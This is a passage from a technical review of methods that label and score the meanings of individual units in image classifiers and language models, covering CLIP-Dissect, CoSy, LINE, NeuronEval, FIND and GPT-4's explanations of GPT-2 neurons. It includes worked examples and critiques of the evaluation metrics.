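The researchers could count correct answers on a classifier's output units. They gave CLIP-Dissect the 1,000 ImageNet class names as its word list and used ImageNet's validation images, and it named 95.0% of a ResNet-50's output units correctly. With cosine similarity in place of soft-WPMI, it named 15.9% correctly. They had picked soft-WPMI from four candidates because it did best on this kind of test, so 95.0% may be slightly too high, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

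When both methods used the Broden images and concepts on a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58.1% of the 267 classes that Broden has a name for, and Network Dissection for 43.8%. Only Network Dissection used Broden's human labels. CLIP-Dissect was also much faster, naming the units of five ResNet-50 layers in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

Accuracy on the ResNet-50 fell to 46.2% when the pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 everyday categories. That is still surprisingly high, because CIFAR-100 has no category for dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly named the units for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A captioner would have written "dolphin", which describes the picture but is the wrong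 name for the unit. CLIP-Dissect can avoid this mistake because it can choose "heron" for pictures without herons, as long as the word fits them better than it fits the top pictures of other units.

### Where the labels went

CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, most of which comes from people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) accurately describes CLIP's role in CLIP-Dissect as soft-labelling the dataset. CLIP-Dissect therefore still relies on human judgements, indirectly through CLIP's training text, and is limited by the gaps in them.

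Some of the resulting errors are easy to see in the first layer of a ResNet-152. CLIP-Dissect named one unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes. It named another "underwater" when the unit probably responded to blue, a mistake that human annotators made too. It also missed that a third unit activated on white backgrounds. People who post a picture of a zebra seldom mention the stripes, and hardly anyone mentions a white background, so CLIP may have learned little about either.

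The word list is easy to extend, but new words help only if CLIP can match them to pictures. Oikarinen and Weng expect the method to work less well on specialised networks, such as those that classify astronomical images. Some units also can't be described in one word. Online workers rated how well the method's names fitted a unit's ten most activating pictures. The names averaged 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for words drawn at random from the list.

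### Testing a description with generated pictures

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) can test a proposed description, such as "polka dots", even if no labelled collection contains that concept. It uses the description as a prompt for a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, and runs the generated pictures through the network. It does the same with a control set of ordinary photographs, typically the validation images of the dataset the network was trained on. If the description is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the controls do.

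The first score is the AUC, here the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control. The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD. It is the mean activation on the generated pictures, $\bar b$, minus the mean on the controls, $\bar a$, in units of the controls' standard deviation $s_a$:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{s_a}$$

The test is useful only if networks respond to generated pictures much as they do to natural ones. Kopf and colleagues compared generated and natural pictures of the same classes in four classifiers. The generated pictures activated the output units slightly more, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. They also scored true and random class names for 50 output units per classifier. True names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy clearly distinguishes correct names from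 unrelated ones, but this is much easier than distinguishing them from names that are almost correct.

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare MILAN and CLIP-Dissect with INVERT, a method introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023). INVERT needs labels for whole images but no outlines, and it names a unit after the concept with the highest AUC on those images. For hidden units in late layers of six networks, the average AUC was 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT may have an advantage because it optimises AUC, one of the two scores used in the comparison. On the other score, MAD, CLIP-Dissect was ahead on most of the networks.

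MILAN's result is hard to interpret because its descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are poor prompts for an image generator. If a unit does respond to white areas, the correct description could get a low score because the generator drew the wrong thing. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable to people, so difficulty in drawing it is partly the description's fault. That is fair for "nothing", but anyone can understand "white areas".

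### Why narrow descriptions score well

Another weakness of testing with generated pictures is that they show only what the description mentions. For example, a unit might respond to dogs and a little less to cats. In a control set of ten photographs, its activation is 5 for a dog, 4 for a cat, and 0 for the other eight, which show other things. Its activation is 5.5 for generated dogs and 4.5 for generated cats. For the description "pet", the generator draws one dog and one cat, and for "dog" it draws two dogs.

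| Description | Activations on generated pictures | AUC | MAD | Correlation on the ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5.5, 5.5 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 0.75 |
| pet | 5.5, 4.5 | 0.95 | 2.14 | 0.99 |

Both CoSy scores, AUC and MAD, rank "dog" above "pet", although "pet" describes the unit almost perfectly. The correlation, which uses photographs chosen without regard to the description, ranks "pet" higher. The CoSy test's images for "dog" never include cats, so the test can't detect that the description leaves them out. If the unit responded equally to dogs and cats, the two descriptions would tie on the CoSy scores, as they do on precision. AUC and MAD both fail the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues propose for scoring formulas.

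Dreyer and colleagues adapted CoSy to evaluate SemanticLens, their own method for naming units. SemanticLens crops a unit's top pictures to the parts that matter for its activation, averages their embeddings, and picks the word with the closest embedding. To score a name, they generate 40 pictures for every word on the list, not just the chosen one. If $m(t)$ is the unit's mean activation on the pictures of word $t$, the score for the chosen word $k$ is

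$$\phi(k) = \frac{m(k) - \min_t m(t)}{\max_t m(t) - \min_t m(t)}$$

A score of 1 means that no other word on the list activates the unit more. The score shows whether a better word was available, but it favours narrow names in the same way. If "dog" has a mean activation of 5.5, "pet" 5.0 and "car" 0, then "dog" scores 1 and "pet" only 0.91.

No method was best in every test. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the highest score with ImageNet's class names was INVERT's (0.797), the highest with Broden's concepts was CLIP-Dissect's (0.490), and the highest with a list containing many object parts was SemanticLens's (0.488).

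Scores from different layers are not comparable. With Broden's concepts, random words averaged 0.086 in the last of the four layers tested and about 0.5 in the first two. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to a small gap between the highest and lowest response in early layers. But the formula divides by that gap, so a small gap alone would not raise the score. A random average of 0.5 means the typical word lies halfway between the extremes, as it would if no word on the list stood out. INVERT's 0.595 in the first layer is therefore less impressive than CLIP-Dissect's 0.490 in the last.

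### LINE: searching with generated pictures

CoSy draws pictures to check a finished description. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, use them to find one. Their method keeps a scoreboard of concepts for each unit and improves it in a loop:

1. Rank the 1,000 ImageNet class names by the unit's activation on photographs of each class. Put the top five on the scoreboard with five random ones.
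2. Give the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask for one new concept of one to three words that relates to the highest scorers.
3. Draw five pictures of the new concept with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network. The concept's score is the unit's mean activation on them.
5. After ten rounds, ask the language model for a summary of the top three concepts, score that too, and return the highest-scoring concept on the board.

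The initial labels for one unit in a scene classifier were "pool table", which scored 0.88, "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model's second proposal, "flat surface", scored only 0.11. Its third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and no later proposal scored nearly as high. The summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66 and was not chosen.

"Weightlifting" is a better name than "pool table" if the aim is to find what activates the unit most. But the unit also responded well to pool tables, and the final name doesn't reflect that. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search tends to follow the best-scoring path and miss whatever else a polysemantic unit responds to. The scoreboard keeps the runners-up, so a user who reads all of it learns more than they would from the name alone.

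LINE also depends partly on human labels. Step 1 uses photographs that people sorted into classes, and the winning name came from this starting list for about three quarters of the units. However, when the researchers cut the list to a random tenth of its entries, the AUC fell by only 0.06 at most, and the language model supplied up to 58% of the final names.

The main comparison covered 100 units from a late layer of each of six networks. It used the two CoSy scores and a test without generated pictures. In that test, the image-text model SigLIP scored how well each validation image matched the unit's name, and the researchers correlated these scores with the unit's activations. "Starting list only" means LINE without the loop.

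| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting list only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues print the correlations multiplied by ten, so their overall figure of 0.47 for LINE means 0.047. One printed value is 1.11, and an unscaled correlation cannot exceed 1.

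LINE's lead on the CoSy scores is large, but two of the methods it was compared with were at a disadvantage. CLIP-Dissect chose from common English words, without the class names that Kopf and colleagues had added to its list. Describe-and-Dissect's code had a bug that affected the two vision transformers. Describe-and-Dissect's correlation averages 0.058 on the four convolutional networks alone, slightly above LINE's 0.056.

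### Optimising the test

For a given unit, the control photographs are the same for every description, so $\bar a$ and $s_a$ in the formula for MAD are constants. Ranking descriptions by MAD therefore gives the same order as ranking them by mean activation on generated pictures, which is what LINE maximises. LINE and CoSy also both generate their pictures with Stable Diffusion XL. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a description on different data from that used to find it, and using new pictures from the same generator only partly follows this advice.

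Zaigrajew and colleagues say they designed LINE's score to align with CoSy, and they tested the effect of the shared generator. When they used a different generator, FLUX, in the loop, LINE's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. LINE still beat the other methods, so the shared generator explains only a small part of its lead.

The shared objective seems to matter more. The loop raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the MAD by almost a quarter, but the correlation barely moved, from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, the best name from the starting list had a higher correlation than LINE's final choice. The search evidently finds concepts that activate the unit more strongly, but these concepts do not describe its behaviour on ordinary photographs much better.

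### How an AUC of 0.95 fits with a correlation of 0.05

These two figures look contradictory, but they can both be right. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 from each class. Suppose a unit's name is "hen" and hens appear only in their own class, so that a share $q = 0.001$ of the images show one. Suppose also that the unit's activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for images without a hen and on $d = 2.3$ for images with one. A random hen then beats a random other image 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95. The correlation between the presence of a hen and the activation is

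$$r = \frac{d\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\sqrt{1 + d^2 q(1-q)}} \approx 0.07$$

The name in this example is correct and the labels are perfect. The correlation is low because the unit's activation also varies across the other 49,950 images, and "hen" explains none of that variation. If the unit's activation were 1 for hens and 0 for everything else, the AUC and the correlation would both be 1. The AUC would rise by only 0.05, so it is a poor guide to how much of a unit's behaviour a name covers.

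Real correlations should be even lower, because SigLIP's scores are imperfect labels. A correlation of 0.047 is therefore compatible with a name that reliably activates the unit. But it does not support Zaigrajew and colleagues' conclusion that LINE's concepts align with the full range of activations, because it accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance (the correlation squared). LINE ranks first overall on this test, but every method leaves almost all of the variance unexplained.

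Joining the top three concepts from the scoreboard into one description raised the average correlation a little, to 0.072, and hardly changed the AUC, which was 0.96. The researchers kept the single names as their main result because the joined ones can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### Editing the concept out of a photograph

Drawing a concept shows whether it is enough to activate the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested whether the concept is needed. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit and asked an image-editing model to remove the thing the unit was named after. When the model removed a volcano or a steam train and kept the rest of the scene, the activations of the units with those names fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the units weren't responding to the surroundings. If the "steam train" unit had responded to railway tracks, for example,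 it should have stayed active.

The test did not always work. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or altered something unrelated, and one unit responded more strongly to an edited picture than to the original. The edited images also sometimes had a different resolution, which seemed to lower activations by itself. A useful control would be to remove an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph, since the name is supported only if removing the named object lowers the activation more. Because the researchers edited only the images, they did not test whether the network relies on the unit.

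## Testing the scores on units whose meaning is known (NeuronEval)

LINE's names did very well on AUC but barely correlated with their units' activations, so how good they seem depends heavily on the score used. To test the scores, Oikarinen and colleagues first rewrote the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in one form, NeuronEval, in which every method compares an activation vector $a$ with a concept vector $c$. The methods differ in the scoring formula, the source of the labels, the probing dataset, and whether each vector entry stands for a whole input or for a single pixel or word. They then compared 18 scores on the same units and labels.

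### Removing and adding labels

Two tests start with a description that fits a unit and deliberately spoil its concept vector. A useful score should fall. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random:

$$c_i^- = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1/2 \end{cases}$$

This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the unit that activates on all pets. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad, such as "animal". If $m$ of the $n$ inputs contain the concept, the test keeps those labels and adds about $m$ new ones at random:

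$$c_i^+ = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_i = 1 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } \frac{m}{n-m} \text{ if } c_i = 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers rescale every score to run from 0 to 1 and count the units whose score falls by more than 0.001. For a set of units $K$, the result is

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,s(a_k, c_k^{\pm}) - s(a_k, c_k) < -0.001\,\bigr]$$

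where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score passes if this share is above 90% in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones.

Take a unit that activates on the first four of twelve images, which are also the only four that contain the concept. The three concept vectors might be

$$\begin{aligned} c &= (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) \\ c^- &= (1,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) \\ c^+ &= (1,1,1,1,1,0,1,0,1,0,0,1) \end{aligned}$$

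With $c^-$, only two of the four activating images have the label, so recall is 0.5, and precision is still 1. With $c^+$, recall is still 1, but only four of the eight labelled images activate the unit, so precision is 0.5. Recall is therefore unaffected by extra labels, and precision by missing ones.

The comparison needs three more scores. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which activation and label agree. AUC is the chance that a random activating input has a higher concept value than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. Inverse AUC, which CoSy and INVERT use, swaps the roles of activation and label. Every score in the table is 1 for the intact vector $c$. The last two columns repeat the example with 10,000 images, and the unit still activates on four of them.

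| Score | Missing, 12 images | Extra, 12 images | Missing, 10,000 images | Extra, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9998 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.9999 | 0.75 |

### Why rare units defeat many scores

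With twelve images, only recall and precision fail a test. With 10,000, accuracy fails both tests because 9,996 images neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and activation and label agree on nearly all of them in either test. AUC also fails the extra-labels test because it compares the four activating images with 9,996 others, only four of which have gained a wrong label. IoU does not change because it leaves out images with neither the activation nor the concept.

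Rare activation is normal because each ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images, and training sparse autoencoders encourages their features to activate rarely. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and activated on anywhere from about one input in two to one in 10,000. They found that most failures appeared only at the low frequencies.

They also ran the tests on real units in eight settings, which covered output and hidden units of image classifiers, attribute units of a concept bottleneck model, linear probes, and output units of two GPT-2 language models. The table gives the average share of units whose score fell. It includes three scores not yet described. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under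 the precision-recall curve, is the average precision across different cut-offs for the concept values, with each precision weighted by the gain in recall.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
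| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | fails |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |

Both CoSy scores, inverse AUC and MAD, fail the missing-labels test. This failure suits tests with generated images, because those tests already lack labels for any ordinary photographs that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only to measure precision, measuring recall on existing images, and combining the two into an F1 score.

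F1 and IoU can do worse than their averages suggest. On the output units of a scene classifier, removing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 56.8% of units, and AUPRC for 84.4%. Correlation and cosine similarity fell for more than 90% of units in all eight settings. The activation cut-off may explain the poor result for F1 and IoU. Suppose 100 images contain the concept but only four of them pass the cut-off, so that the IoU is 4/100 = 0.04. After half the labels are removed, whether the IoU falls depends on chance. It is 2/52, or about 0.04, if two of the four activating images keep their label, and 3/51, or about 0.06, if three do.

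The hidden units had no known descriptions, so the researchers used the class label with the highest IoU. This favours IoU and F1, because random changes to labels chosen to maximise IoU will seldom raise it. Real mistakes are also not random, so the researchers replaced the random subsets and supersets with real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and the same five scores passed.

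A score can also be wrong because the probing dataset is too small. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error. For inverse AUC, with $n$ random inputs of which a share $\rho$ contain the concept, the error is with 95% probability at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

With 10,000 images, this limit is 0.03 if half of them contain the concept and 0.43 if one in a thousand does. Typical errors are smaller than these worst cases. In simulations, accuracy converged to its true value fastest, for both common and rare concepts. Fast convergence is a poor reason to choose accuracy, since a score that barely depends on the description is easy to estimate.

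The scores that pass are still sensitive to wrong labels. In their crowd-sourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that online workers mislabel about 13% of images. Suppose a concept occurs in one image in a thousand, a unit activates on exactly those images, and one worker labels each image. Recall is 0.87, but the worker also marks about 130 of every thousand images that lack the concept, so the correlation drops to about 0.07 even though the description is perfect.

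Their remedy is to treat each answer as evidence. If the concept has a prior probability of 1% and two workers both say it is present, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

so the image enters the concept vector as 0.31 instead of 1. The researchers got the most accurate results when the prior for each image came from SigLIP.

### Top-and-random samples

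Labelling a whole probing dataset is expensive, so many studies of language models use a top-and-random sample, where half the inputs are among those that activate the unit most and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. Correlation passes both tests on the full data but fails the extra-labels test on these samples.

If a unit activates on 1% of inputs and matches its concept perfectly, its 25 top inputs all contain the concept, so they can't gain a wrong label. Each of the 25 random inputs has about a 1% chance of carrying one. The chance that none of them does is $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$, so the spoiled description gets the same score as the right one in about 78% of cases. In the researchers' simulation, the score fell for 22.6% of such units, close to the calculated 22%. A top-and-random correlation therefore behaves much like recall.

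Sampling top inputs more often is harmless if the formula corrects for it. If an input was ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be under random sampling, it should count one tenth as much.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a further problem in a published set of such samples. OpenAI had GPT-4 predict the activations of GPT-2 XL neurons, token by token, from their descriptions. In OpenAI's data files, the five texts that activate each neuron most come first. Chen wrote a rule that uses only this order and ignores the description and the text. Over 400 neurons, the rule's predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

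Such a rule can work because tokens in the top texts have higher activations on average. A prediction that is constant within each text can reach a correlation of at most

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between texts}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

which averaged 0.288 for these neurons. Chen chose the file-order rule after looking at the data, so its score may be slightly optimistic, and the comparison does not show that GPT-4 relied on the same cue. It does mean that a correlation of 0.16 on these samples is weak evidence for a description. Rankings of descriptions by such scores may still be right.

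### Ranking descriptions of known units

In their second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues use units whose correct descriptions are known, such as a classifier's output units. They score every pairing of a unit with a description, rank all the pairs in one list, and compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random guessing. This test is harder than picking the best description for each unit separately, because the scores also have to be comparable between units.

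The paper variously gives the number of settings as ten, eight and four. Ten is right, since the detailed results cover ten settings and their averages match the published overall figures. The table also shows two of these settings, both with human labels for an ImageNet classifier. One uses only the 1,000 classes, and the other adds 400 broader categories, both as units and as possible descriptions.

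| Score | Average of ten settings | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| MAD | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

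Every score in the table is nearly perfect on the 1,000 classes. The classes do not overlap, so a wrong name shares no images with the right one, and almost any formula gives it a lower score. The broader categories add wrong answers that are partly right. Recall then drops to 0.08, because a broad category scores as well as the correct class. Ordinary output units are therefore an easy test for a describer or a score.

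The quality of the labels matters about as much as the formula. With the broader categories included, correlation's result fell from 0.94 to 0.70 when SigLIP supplied the labels instead of people. AUPRC did better than correlation in all three classifier settings with SigLIP labels, so correlation may not be the best metric when a model supplies the labels.

Cosine similarity came second, but it has a defect that the two label tests don't detect. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the attribute units in a bottleneck model, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other score changed. The next layer of a network can cancel such a constant, so adding it doesn't change what a unit means. Correlation avoids the problem because it subtracts the mean.

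### How well the meaning of an output unit is known

Engineers train each output unit to recognize the class it is named after. A trained unit can do this correctly on nearly every photograph while relying on something else in the picture. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for such cases in ImageNet classifiers.

They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the hidden units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. A unit's contribution is its mean activation on images the network assigned to the class, multiplied by its weight for that class. Online workers saw the five images that activated each unit most, with the important regions highlighted, and judged whether the unit focused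 on the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units focused on something other than the main object. At least one such unit appeared in 93 classes, and all five units were of this kind for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

The researchers then tested an ordinary ResNet-50. They took 65 training images for each class and unit and added noise only where the unit was active:

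$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $m$ is the unit's activation map, with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a person can still recognise everything in the picture.

The network was 95.4% accurate on "drake", the male duck. Adding noise to any of the surrounding features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to parts of the bird, such as its head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The answer key for this output unit is "drake", and that name would score very well in an ordinary test. But if every drake in the probing dataset is on water, "drake" and "drake on water" have the same concept vector, and none of the 18 scores can distinguish them. The answer key is "drake" rather than "drake on water" only because "drake" was the training target. Yan and colleagues imagine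 a similar problem in medicine, where a neuron is described as detecting lung opacity on chest X-rays but actually responds to a hospital's markings.

Singla and Feizi chose many of the classes because classifiers were especially good or bad at them, so 93 of 232 is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole. The workers based their first judgement on five top images, but a second group confirmed that the focus was the same across the 65 images for 95% of the 160 units. The highlighted regions differ in size, but results were similar when the researchers equalised the amount of noise.

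Two of NeuronEval's ten settings use bird attributes from CUB as the answer key, one with the attribute units of a concept bottleneck model and one with linear probes. Saralajew and colleagues showed in 2026 that attribute units trained on the usual voted labels often respond to the wrong part of the bird, so the meaning of those units is also less certain than "known" suggests.

This probably doesn't change the ranking of the scores. For a score to do well, the class name only has to fit its unit better than the other names on the list, and "drake" surely fits better than "goldfish". The experiment cannot show whether a score would be higher for "drake" than for a more faithful description that isn't on the list.

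### Functions written by the experimenters

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote their own units for the *FIND* benchmark, which contains more than 2,000 small functions. Most are split equally between numerical formulas and operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a word. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Some of these map one thing to another, such as countries to capitals, with an exception for one continent. Others behave like neurons that respond to one concept or to either of two.

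The synthetic neurons run on Vicuna-13B, a language model instructed to answer 1 if a word is associated with the chosen concept and 0 if not. The activation is

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to the two answers. Words that people had associated with a neuron's concept produced an average activation of 0.85, and words chosen for other concepts 0.08.

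A describer has to work out the function from its outputs. In the main method, a language model agent chooses inputs, reads the results and tries again. For a neuron built to respond to road transport, GPT-4 tried "car" (0.98), "bus" (0.98), "boat" (0.0004) and other words, and concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles, which is close to the intended meaning. However, "bicycle" produced only 0.41, so even the experimenters' own description does not fully predict this neuron's output. The formulas and string operations don't have this problem because their code defines exactly what they do.

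A separate language model grades each verbal description by using it to pick which of three examples comes from the function. The table gives GPT-4's success rates for the functions that imitate parts of a language model. "Given examples" means the describer receives a fixed set of inputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated, and cannot try others.

| Function | Agent chooses inputs | Given examples | Examples, then agent |
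|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron for one or two concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relation | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The agent often began with simple words such as "apple" or "dog", which don't activate a neuron for arachnids. The examples came from lists that people had compiled for each function, so human knowledge of the answer helped the describer find it. For a real unit, the examples have to be the inputs from a large dataset that activate it most, and these may share features by accident.

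The marking is also fairly lenient. If the three words are "bus", "Athena" and "GPU", the description "transport" leads to the same choice as "road transport". The researchers report that this method still distinguishes such descriptions better than asking a model to grade them directly. But for string operations, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 82% of the time, while its code reproduced the function exactly only 23% of the time.

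The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often captured the general behaviour but missed a local exception. One function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 around $x = 5.7$. The agent measured 8.05 at 5 and 3.81 at 6, but wrote that the fall lies between −6 and 0. With a real neuron, an error like this could easily go unnoticed, because nobody has a formula to check against. These results are from 2023 models, and current ones would very probably do better.

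Schwettmann and colleagues intended the benchmark as a test for describers before anyone applies them to real networks. Failure is informative because a describer that misses the exception in a short function will probably miss one in a hidden unit. Success is weaker evidence because the experimenters built each function from a phrase or formula, so a good description always existed. A hidden unit in a trained network may have no good description. CLIP-Dissect, for example, named nearly all of a ResNet-50's output units correctly, but its names for hidden units correlated only weakly with activations in the crowd-sourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues. Rater errors account for some of that gap, and units that no single phrase fits probably account for more.

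FIND's functions also have no later layers that could use their output, so they test only claims about what activates a unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists two ways to build whole networks with a known mechanism. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, or train a network so that interventions on chosen parts have effects fixed in advance. Descriptions of contribution and reliance can then also be checked against a known answer. Such networks are small and unusually tidy, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large ones.

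## Explaining the neurons of language models in words

The hidden neurons of a language model have no known meanings to check a description against, and there are far too many for people to describe by hand. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a much larger model, GPT-4, to write a short explanation of each one. GPT-4 also checked each explanation by trying to predict the neuron's activations from it. Nobody labelled a neuron or a text, so the method is label-free in the stricter sense, although GPT-4 learned what words mean from human writing.

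These neurons are in the model's MLP layers, which process one token at a time, so each neuron produces one activation per token. Attention layers have already brought in information from earlier tokens, so a neuron can respond to "bank" in a sentence about rivers but not in one about loans.

### Explain, simulate and score

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the tokens and activations from the 20 texts that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 then explained the neuron in a phrase such as "days of the week". In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the explanation and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. The predictions serve as the concept vector, so GPT-4 supplies both the description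 and the labels.

The example below applies the method to one short passage, with invented activations on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation is "days of the week", but the neuron responds strongly only to Wednesday.

| Token | Classes | meet | on | Wednesday | but | never | on | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

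The means are 1.5 and 2, the variances 6.5 and 12, and the covariance is 7, so the score is

$$\frac{7}{\sqrt{6.5 \times 12}} \approx 0.79$$

That would be a very good score for a GPT-2 XL neuron, even though the explanation is wrong about one of the two days in the passage. If the passage had stopped after "but", the score would have been 0.99.

Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, which puts the predicted activations back into the model. Let $m(x)$ be GPT-2 XL's probabilities for the next token at each position of text $x$. Let $m(x, s)$ be the same probabilities when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and $m(x, \mu)$ the probabilities when the neuron's mean activation replaces them everywhere. The ablation score is

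$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D(m(x,s),\,m(x))\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[D(m(x,\mu),\,m(x))\bigr]}$$

where $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, averaged over the positions. If the mean activation moves the probabilities by 0.010 and the simulated activations move them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that the model's output is the same with the simulated activations as with the real ones. This calculation was expensive, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Otherwise, an explanation might have worked as a kind of code, useful for prediction but meaningless to a reader.

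Most of the explanations did badly. OpenAI's announcement, also called *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147 on top-and-random samples, which tend not to reveal when a description is too broad. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its explanations raised the scores, as did using a more capable model to write the explanations, but people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

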